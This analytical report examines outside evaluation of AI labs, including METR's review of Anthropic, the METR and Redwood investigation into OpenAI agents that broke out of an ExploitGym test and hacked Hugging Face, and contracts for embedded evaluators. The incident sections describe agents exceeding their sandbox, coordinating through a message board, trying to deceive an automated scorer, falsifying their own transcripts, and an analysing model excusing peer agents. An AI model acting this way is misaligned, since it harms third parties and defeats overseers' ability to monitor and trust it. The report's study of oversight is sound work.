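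On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR but could not share the redacted information (White 2026). Byrne wrote back the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026). He accepted that there was a case for withholding commercial secrets from the public, but not from a committee that had to judge the risks.

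Anthropic's reason for redacting is better than most. Many people who worry about an AI race would not want a company to publish instructions for speeding it up, and disclosing a secret that helps a competitor commercially may also make the race more dangerous. But the argument is weaker when the request is for confidential access, because the remaining danger is a leak. Anthropic could reduce that danger by letting a few members or advisers read the report on its premises, as hospitals do with medical records.

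It is harder to tell whether METR's finding changed what Anthropic did. Within about three months, the company went from publicly saying "not yet by a factor of 2" to telling investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing came out a few days before METR's assessment. But Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. Mowshowitz notes that it had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in one system card and about 1.7 times in another.

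On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two larger changes, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The wait is a real safeguard, though much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. METR's finding may have helped persuade him, but there is no good evidence that it caused either change. He had already called for companies to slow down in September, while METR was still working, and White connects the company's voluntary steps to his essays rather than to METR.

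### Does publishing criticism show that the system works?

Companies can fairly argue that they deserve credit for allowing and publishing criticism. Anthropic chose to invite METR, show it the private risk report and let it write that the public version could have been more informative. It also published Apollo's advice in the document that accompanied its product, which a company that wanted only praise would not have done. Mowshowitz regretted METR's redactions but thought them worth accepting if the alternative was no report. Evaluators would also learn less if companies were treated worse for opening their files than for keeping them shut.

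Publication is useful even when nothing changes immediately. After METR explained why the staff survey was weak, Anthropic could not easily rely on a similar one, because it could expect the same objection. Byrne could ask for the missing evidence only because METR had disclosed that it was missing.

But outsiders see only the reviews that companies allow and the parts that they leave in. Anthropic deserves credit for not using its veto over the October review, but we can't infer from this how it would have treated a more damaging one. People who had read only Facebook's civil rights audit might have thought the company was unusually open to criticism, and they would have been badly wrong about India. A company that published every mild criticism and withheld the worst would have a public record much like an honest company's.

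The timing of METR's access also favored Anthropic, whether or not anyone intended it. METR had little time and information for its test of Mythos 5 before deployment, when a bad result could have delayed the model. It got far better access in the autumn, for an assessment that wasn't tied to any release. The better access made METR's findings more reliable, but Anthropic could agree with them without withdrawing or postponing a product.

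To some extent, companies in the other cases were also more willing to publish a criticism or correct a report than to let an outsider's finding determine what they sold. Apollo's advice came closest to affecting a release, but Anthropic decided on its own that it had fixed the problem.

If Byrne's committee gets the full report, it could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. The committee would still need METR to explain which requests Anthropic had refused, since the full report can't include evidence METR never received.

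## What happened when OpenAI invited investigators after the Hugging Face attack?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders study a serious failure, the Hugging Face attack, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned risks that had not yet caused harm.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve hidden text called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many instead communicated with one another, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials, private code and a limited amount of other private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents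 were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". This became the common account. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), for example, described a plot to steal the test answers. Other questions were still unanswered, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

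METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents on 28 July. The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed on terms with OpenAI, and their three investigators arrived that evening.

### How two days became six

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. They also had part of the contents of the message board that the agents had improvised. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full contents of the board, but the board's contents came late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts.

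OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. This time they found a way to test how much they were missing, by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found who had written only three of those. The investigators reported the gap in their next draft. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test and concluded that the investigators had roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

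For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board, and it told the investigators what the search was. They repeated their test and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in their set. The true share missing could still be around 5 percent, but it could not plausibly be 70 percent.

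This test is probably the most useful part of the investigation for other evaluators to copy. An outsider who depends on an organization for data can rarely tell what it has left out. The message board gave the investigators an independent list of what the agents had done, which they could check the transcripts against. Agents could have altered the board, because they had gained enough access to do so a day before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that they had.

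The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, and nearly all of the final analysis rests on the larger set of transcripts. Their freedom to publish the limits of their data also helped. After the second visit, OpenAI could either supply more transcripts or let readers learn that the independent report was missing most of the attack. We can't tell how much this influenced OpenAI. The Post Office, by contrast, had responded to Second Sight's requests for files by ending its contract.

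OpenAI was also generous in other ways. Nine of its researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth, at an unusually busy time, and the company raised the investigators' rate limits on its models. METR took no fee and spent most of its roughly $400,000 in free credits on having those models read the transcripts.

### What the scope left out

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to a server that was later involved in the attack, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible for a study of the attack itself, but in practice the period was shorter because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates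 as 7 to 13 July, which describes the evidence more accurately than the dates in the agreement.

The agreement also listed seven questions. Six were about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behavior.

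The agreement left out three subjects that METR had proposed the day before. The investigators did not study whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

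If OpenAI meant these limits to keep its worst problems out of the report, it then undid much of the benefit, because it published a good deal of unflattering material itself. On 26 August, the day the investigators' report came out, OpenAI released its own technical report. It disclosed that:

- agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training in May, and one of its teams had noticed some of this activity later that month;
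- on 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to the ExploitGym test and the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test;
- training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and this kind of behavior had become more common over time;
- on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

So the scope didn't hide these facts, but it prevented METR and Redwood from checking what OpenAI said about them. OpenAI wrote that the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for its response in early July. That may well be true, but it also defends the company's managers, and an outsider would want to see the messages and interview the people involved. OpenAI had hired other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they did not publish their own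 report alongside METR's.

The same applies to OpenAI's most reassuring claim, that models in its new test were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI based this claim on preliminary experiments on its own models. The effectiveness of safeguards was among the subjects the agreement excluded.

The question OpenAI added was fair, even though it invited an answer that partly blamed a benchmark others had written. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. OpenAI's own figures strongly support this finding. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks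 discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But a faulty benchmark doesn't explain why the agents responded to an impossible task by attacking another company. Explaining that would require studying their training, which the investigators could not do.

### Where the accounts differed

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the investigators' report. The three accounts agreed about the outline of the attack. The table compares them on four subjects.

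| Subject | OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI on 26 August | METR and Redwood on 26 August | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why agents attacked | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to find solutions, though many were also worried about the grader | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked | Contradicts July; changes the emphasis of August |
| Falsified records | Not mentioned | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts falsified in places | Apparent contradiction |
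| Number of agents | Not mentioned | A "swarm" or "collective" | About 1,200 communicated, of which about 700 joined the attack | Addition |
| Models responsible | Several, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly an internal research model | Internal model about 95%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% | Addition |

OpenAI's July statement read as though a few models had escaped and gone looking for something. The investigators described agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, assigned work to one another and set up rules for settling conflicts. Some agents risked failing the test themselves because the result might help others.

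Wijk and colleagues also described the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, which Forlini noticed was missing from OpenAI's technical report. They did not print the prompt, but they reported that it told each agent to exploit one specific weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore had clear notice that they were cheating.

Many also recognized in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another, which had helped start the attack, blocked a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

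### Were the agents stealing answers?

The investigators' finding about the agents' motives was the clearest challenge to OpenAI's account. A motive here means only the reason an agent gave in its chain of thought, which may not have caused its behavior.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so they had no need to steal flags from Hugging Face. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them unless they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They spent most of their effort looking for ways to deceive the scorer. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it".

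The belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its flag. Any of the agents could have submitted the flag and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

To measure motives, the investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found some interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and some interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts in 89. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these judgments carefully, but about 15 of the 60 would have to belong in the other group for the two to tie.

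OpenAI's original account was partly right. An agent that already had its flag might still look for a worked example of how to get it by the permitted route, which would have satisfied even the scorer the agents imagined. The 89 percent figure suggests that many agents were looking for such an example, although a lot of them had already concluded that their own task had no permitted solution. The agents seem to have been looking for anything that would help them pass, and their main target was usually information about the scorer.

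OpenAI did not settle on one explanation. In its technical report, it repeated the older account that models tried to steal solutions from Hugging Face. In the shorter post, it called looking up solutions "a primary driver" but also explained that most agents already had the flag, and that many kept attacking because of the supposed grader. This latter explanation is close to what METR and Redwood had found. OpenAI may have learned it from their drafts, which it had read, or its own researchers may have reached the same conclusion. The technical report's explanation is less accurate than the post's.

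If agents are only trying to get answers, a company can keep the answers where agents can't reach them to help prevent another attack. If agents are trying to deceive whatever is checking their work, the company also has to protect the checks and the records those checks rely on.

### Did the agents falsify the record?

The disagreement about falsified records is harder to resolve. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had disguised an action as something else. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent seemed to run a harmless command, but the recorded output was a word it had planted. Agents also aimed to remove earlier evidence of cheating, but the team found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

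OpenAI acknowledged that agents had tried to tamper with their records, but wrote that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This statement and the investigators' finding would both be true if graders and monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators received. OpenAI may also have been referring only to attempts to change the records afterwards, on which the two reports agree. But the investigators thought a grader checking for cheating would probably have used transcripts like theirs, in which case OpenAI's statement would be wrong or at least misleading.

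A short exchange before publication could have cleared up this inconsistency. From 19 August, a week before both reports came out, OpenAI had METR and Redwood's draft, which included the findings on falsified transcripts. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so only OpenAI had an opportunity to address the inconsistency.

### Using a suspect to examine the evidence

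The investigators acknowledged that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol instead of reading every transcript themselves, a weakness that had little to do with OpenAI's terms. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators had the larger set only for the last two days. To read all of it, each of the three would have had to finish about 200 transcripts a day. GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

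GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second copy of the model to check the summary, and it suggested that the first had made the behavior sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. The investigators saw no clear case of the model lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

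This should make readers most cautious about the reassuring findings, such as the investigators' report that agents rarely seemed to think about evading human detection. If the model doing the search was inclined to excuse other agents, it would have missed some of the evidence. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable because the investigators could check them against the board. A model from another company might have searched the transcripts better, although OpenAI would understandably have objected to sending private transcripts to a competitor.

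The investigators also had no access to the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI said it had cut off all access to the model after the incident, even for its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't run the obvious test of changing the instructions or the task to see whether the model still attacked.

### What OpenAI could edit

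OpenAI used its right to redact non-public information, generally citing intellectual property. It removed details about how it had trained and used the internal model, parts of the account of how its systems worked, and some figures, such as the size of the agents' computing budgets.

OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could read. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can at least tell which words an agent produced. OpenAI had some reason to impose a limit, since competitors can learn about a model from its raw reasoning. But an agent's own words are more useful than a summary for judging its motive, especially since the investigators admit they weren't always sure what a passage meant.

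The first page has a redaction summary statement, in which the investigators write that, except where they have noted it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The two sides usually agreed on wording to mark a redaction where it occurred, and the statement covers cases where they could not. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the text describe it, the investigators could have used the statement to warn readers that something was missing.

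This is a good practice and places very little burden on the company. Readers of an ordinary redacted report can't tell whether the redactions hide a trade secret or the main finding. Here, three people who saw the unredacted version have answered that question under their own names. Their answer still depends on their own judgment of what was important, which nobody else can check.

The statement also applies only to information that OpenAI removed. OpenAI commented on successive drafts four times between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many of these changes were probably improvements, but an organization can also use changes in emphasis and tone to soften a report without removing any facts, as the LSE GV314 Group's survey of British researchers found.

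METR admitted that worry about deterring future invitations affected its drafting. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but a sympathetic reader can accept that and still suspect that the report is somewhat kinder to OpenAI than it would otherwise have been. For example, the investigators thanked OpenAI several times for its openness, and while the thanks seem deserved, they could also help the investigators get invited again.

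Publishing the earlier drafts would have let readers judge this for themselves. METR had done something similar with its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report. Doing so here would have been more complicated because the first drafts used incomplete data and contained mistakes. A list of the changes made at OpenAI's request, with any trade secrets removed, would have avoided that problem.

### Was the investigation independent?

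Critics thought the terms prevented real independence. OpenAI had chosen the dates, approved the questions, supplied the data and edited the result. It could refuse to invite METR or Redwood again if it disliked what they wrote. OpenAI had also gained good publicity from an "independent" investigation that could not examine its training, its safeguards or its managers' decisions. Some wanted an investigator with legal powers and editorial freedom, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

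METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, when it could not be sure what they would find. It showed them more than a thousand transcripts with the raw reasoning intact and gave them more data when they showed they needed it. Before this, the public would normally have had only the company's own account of such an incident.

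The critics are right that the investigation's scope was narrow. METR and Redwood said almost nothing about whether OpenAI was negligent, so their report isn't a verdict on the company. But on the questions they were allowed to ask, they published an answer that contradicted OpenAI's public explanation of the attack. OpenAI could probably have blocked much of the supporting evidence, since the transcripts were not public, but it didn't.

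That would be stronger evidence of openness if the finding had been more damaging to OpenAI. The company had already admitted that its agents had hacked another company. The finding that they did so to deceive a scorer rather than to steal answers made the behavior more worrying, but added little to OpenAI's legal or commercial problems. A finding that managers had ignored clear warnings would have tested the terms better, but the agreement excluded it.

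The value of this precedent therefore depends on which parts other companies copy. Copying the access, the completeness test and the redaction statement would be useful. If companies also copied the exclusions, outsiders would keep explaining what AI agents had done while companies investigated their own part in it.

### Three dismissals in October

Six weeks after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story of 9 October, the company cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

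The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

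Korbak explained only his own dismissal, and his account does not show that Wang lost the job over contact with METR.

No one has established a link between the dismissals and what METR and Redwood wrote. OpenAI had reviewed their report and approved its release, so publishing it is very unlikely to have been the breach. Korbak did not say which communications the company objected to, and they may have been unrelated to Hugging Face. The timing and the mention of METR are good reasons to ask OpenAI for more information, but they are not evidence that it was punishing anyone for an adverse finding.

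Either account could be correct, or both could be partly correct. Inviting an evaluator does not free employees to tell it everything they know, and a company may reasonably discipline someone who passes on secrets without permission. It may also be unable to explain such a case fully in public without revealing the secret itself or private details about the employee. But "sensitive information" is a broad phrase, and at an AI company it could cover almost anything an evaluator would find useful. OpenAI could make its account more convincing by publishing the policy or letting someone independent compare it with what the three researchers did.

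The dismissals may affect later evaluations even if OpenAI was justified. METR's investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data in July and August, and they learned what to ask for partly from staff who were willing to explain how the transcripts had been selected and what might be missing. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job over his contact with METR, and doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, will probably be more careful about volunteering such information. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it, which would be a form of embedded assessment.

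The published terms of the Hugging Face investigation covered what METR and Redwood could say about OpenAI, but not what OpenAI's employees could safely tell them.

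## What do contracts between AI companies and evaluators allow each side to do?

Between November 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI moved from contracts that let it veto an evaluator's report to agreements that let it request redactions. It also began letting evaluators describe those agreements publicly. The newer terms still give OpenAI considerable control, especially over findings about models it hasn't released.

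### From written approval to requested redactions

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, published by OpenAI in November 2025, includes an appendix with excerpts from the company's contracts with the outside groups that tested its models before release. Evaluators could use their results for research and academic publication, but only after submitting the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". This gave OpenAI a veto over publication, much like the clause Betty Dong signed in 1988.

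OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It named three reports published after such a review, by METR, Apollo Research and the testing group Irregular. The excerpt set no limit on the grounds for refusal, so an evaluator with a result that embarrassed OpenAI had to trust the company not to block publication. OpenAI may never have refused approval for reasons other than confidentiality or accuracy.

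The definition of confidential information was also broad. It included the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator needed permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under. It also included anything the evaluator discovered by using a model, version or snapshot that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date. A finding could become easier to publish once the model came out, but only if the evaluator had tested the version that OpenAI released. Companies often change a model between an early test and its release, sometimes because of what the test found. If Anthropic had used the same terms, Apollo would have needed permission to publish its advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic never released that version.

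Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, was less restrictive. It let researchers publish results from publicly available versions without written approval and ended most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* set out what evaluators should tell readers, including which claim they tested, how much computing power the model could use and how they checked for cheating. It did not address the terms for publishing their findings.

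OpenAI returned to those terms on 22 September, in a set of priorities and principles by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model or using it internally. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported the argument, whether staff had followed its conditions, and whether training rewarded models for deception. Ahmad wanted assessors to have good enough access to "reach their own conclusions".

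Under these principles, a company would get time to fix problems before the assessors published, and could request redactions. A request gives the company less control than a right of approval, if the assessor can refuse it. Allowing time for fixes makes sense for a security flaw, but it is riskier when the only fix is to retrain the model. Retraining could take months, and readers would learn of the problem only after the company had stopped using the flawed model.

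### The September pledges

On 12 September, ten days before those principles came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than the principles by pledging to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Dario Amodei had already committed Anthropic to doing the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's pledge followed the alarm over the Hugging Face attack.

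The argument for such access is that tests of a finished model can miss serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public can use it. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. An outsider with access only to the final model can't examine those procedures. Apollo also points out that the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack began much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

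Neither company's phrase has an agreed meaning, and not every employee can see everything, so evaluators quickly tried to set some conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the company. It also asked evaluators to be open about their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. It asked companies to embed several organizations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

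Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. By contrast, the terms of METR's short October review would have allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

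Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve because an embedded evaluator relies on its host for everything it sees. Unlike METR, Accenture advises many businesses on technology, so readers of its assessments would also need to know whether it has other significant dealings with Anthropic. The forum's letter would rule out such dealings.

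METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research isn't a fair test of the new arrangement, because most of that work took place before the October announcement.

Google DeepMind's commitment is less specific. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for embedding evaluators in AI companies, as did Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed their calls. Google had also taken part in METR's pilot early in 2026, but the terms of that one study don't establish what an evaluator working inside Google DeepMind for longer could publish.

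Anthropic and OpenAI also made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that promise while giving the evaluators very little access. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the program plausibly met the Accord's commitment but not Altman's.

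### The four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organizations would work inside the company, each on a different part of its safety work.

Apollo Research will investigate the most ambitious question, which is whether OpenAI's models covertly try to escape their developers' control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not encourage such attempts, that strong tests do not provoke them, that models have not made any during internal use, and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect them.

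METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for achieving a goal. This includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems a second time.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers.

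The table compares the terms the parties have disclosed. OpenAI's announcement also contains general protocols on disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, so a dash does not mean an agreement lacks that term.

| | Apollo | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring records | Model internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own platform | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected tests; transcripts; safety cases |
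| Payment | — | — | Takes no fees from AI companies | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Staff approval | — | — | — | OpenAI approves each person |
| Prior review | Yes, implied by OpenAI's right to request redactions | — | — | Yes |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits on publication | Two public reports planned; limits on using what employees say | Will publish findings as the work progresses | — | No results about internal-only models |
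| Employee conversations | Pre-approved staff; publication needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | — | — | — |
| Meta-transparency | May explain limits, redactions and refused confirmations | — | — | Will report refused requests; may say if redactions affected its conclusions |
| Escalation | — | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee, or the committee directly |
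| Conflicts of interest | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Needs good relations with AI companies | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts |

Transluce has disclosed by far the most about its contract terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those terms may look stricter than other evaluators' partly because Transluce published them.

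OpenAI could exclude critics through its power to approve Transluce's staff. Transluce describes this power as a way to screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate reasons for a company to vet people who will work in its offices. The arrangement would be tested if OpenAI rejected someone with a record of criticizing it and cited confidentiality. Transluce has promised to document the conditions it worked under, so it might be able to disclose such a rejection.

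Goodfire fits the definition of an assessor least well. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable without being bought. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy the company, which gives Goodfire an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. However, Goodfire may well affect OpenAI's models more than the other three will, because the researchers who train those models will be using its findings.

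OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make someone wait before moving between two organizations. These rules help when an evaluator might hope for a job at the company, but they do less when the evaluator hopes to be invited back to do another evaluation.

### Can OpenAI veto a finding?

According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms contradict some headlines, which described OpenAI as having a veto over what the assessors find.

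This is much better than the 2025 contract, but the word "simply" leaves some room for argument. Nearly any serious finding about an unreleased model will involve confidential information, so OpenAI will usually have another reason to give when it wants something removed. If it asks to remove too much, Apollo's main protection is the right to tell readers that the redactions weakened the report.

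Apollo accepted a tighter rule for discussions with OpenAI employees. It can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a colleague had switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo's copy of the monitoring records shows a gap, Apollo can report the gap. If the records don't cover that week, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can tell the public that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits the conclusions.

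Requiring OpenAI's confirmation gives the company control over testimony against itself, which is closer to a veto than anything in the redaction clause. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer can misremember or repeat a rumor, and a public report should not present either as fact. But an evaluator could deal with that by describing the source's role and its own confidence in the account, as journalists and inquiries do.

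### A serious failure in an internal-only model

Transluce's terms ban one kind of result outright. For example, suppose Transluce reads 1,000 transcripts from a model that OpenAI uses only internally. In 40 of them, the model deceived its testers, and OpenAI's own evaluation caught none of the 40. This is the kind of failure Transluce is looking for.

OpenAI would learn of a problem with the evaluation first, because Transluce's staff will be working on site and OpenAI has the right to receive their report before its release. The researchers who can fix it would therefore get the information they need, perhaps within hours if Transluce tells them directly.

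Transluce says its agreement with OpenAI "prevents us from publishing results related to internal-only models", so it could not publish the result, even with the commercially sensitive parts removed. Transluce could object to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees the company's safety work. It could also go straight to the committee. But the process ends inside OpenAI and its parent foundation, and Transluce would have little basis for an appeal because the agreement already bans publication.

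The committee would receive the complete, unredacted findings, including the 40 transcripts if Transluce put them in its report. This protection is valuable because OpenAI's managers could not hide the failure from the board members who oversee them. Second Sight might have fared better with such a right at the Post Office, though the directors there had their own reasons to resist its findings. The terms Transluce lists do not require the committee to act on the findings or tell anyone else about them.

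Transluce could tell the public that it had tested at least one internal-only model, that it could not publish those results, and which requests for access OpenAI had refused. It is less clear whether Transluce could also say that it had found something serious. It has the right to say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it describes that right in connection with redactions. Saying that the internal model had failed badly would arguably count as a result related to that model, which Transluce could not publish.

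If Transluce can disclose only the ban, readers won't be able to tell whether anything is wrong, because the same notice would appear in the report even if the internal model had behaved perfectly.

Transluce might avoid part of the problem by repeating the work on a publicly available model. But suppose the released model deceived its testers in only five of 1,000 transcripts. Transluce could publish a rate of 0.5 percent, while the committee would know that the newer model's rate was 4 percent. Every number in the public report would be true, but readers would get much too favorable an impression of OpenAI's tests.

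If OpenAI had already released the model that produced the 40 deceptive transcripts, the ban would not apply, and Transluce could publish the failure after OpenAI's review. OpenAI could ask it to remove the transcripts and details of the internal evaluation as non-public information. Even with those removed, Transluce could still give its judgment that the evaluation had missed serious deception, and say whether the redactions had meaningfully limited what it could conclude. The committee would receive the same unredacted report as before.

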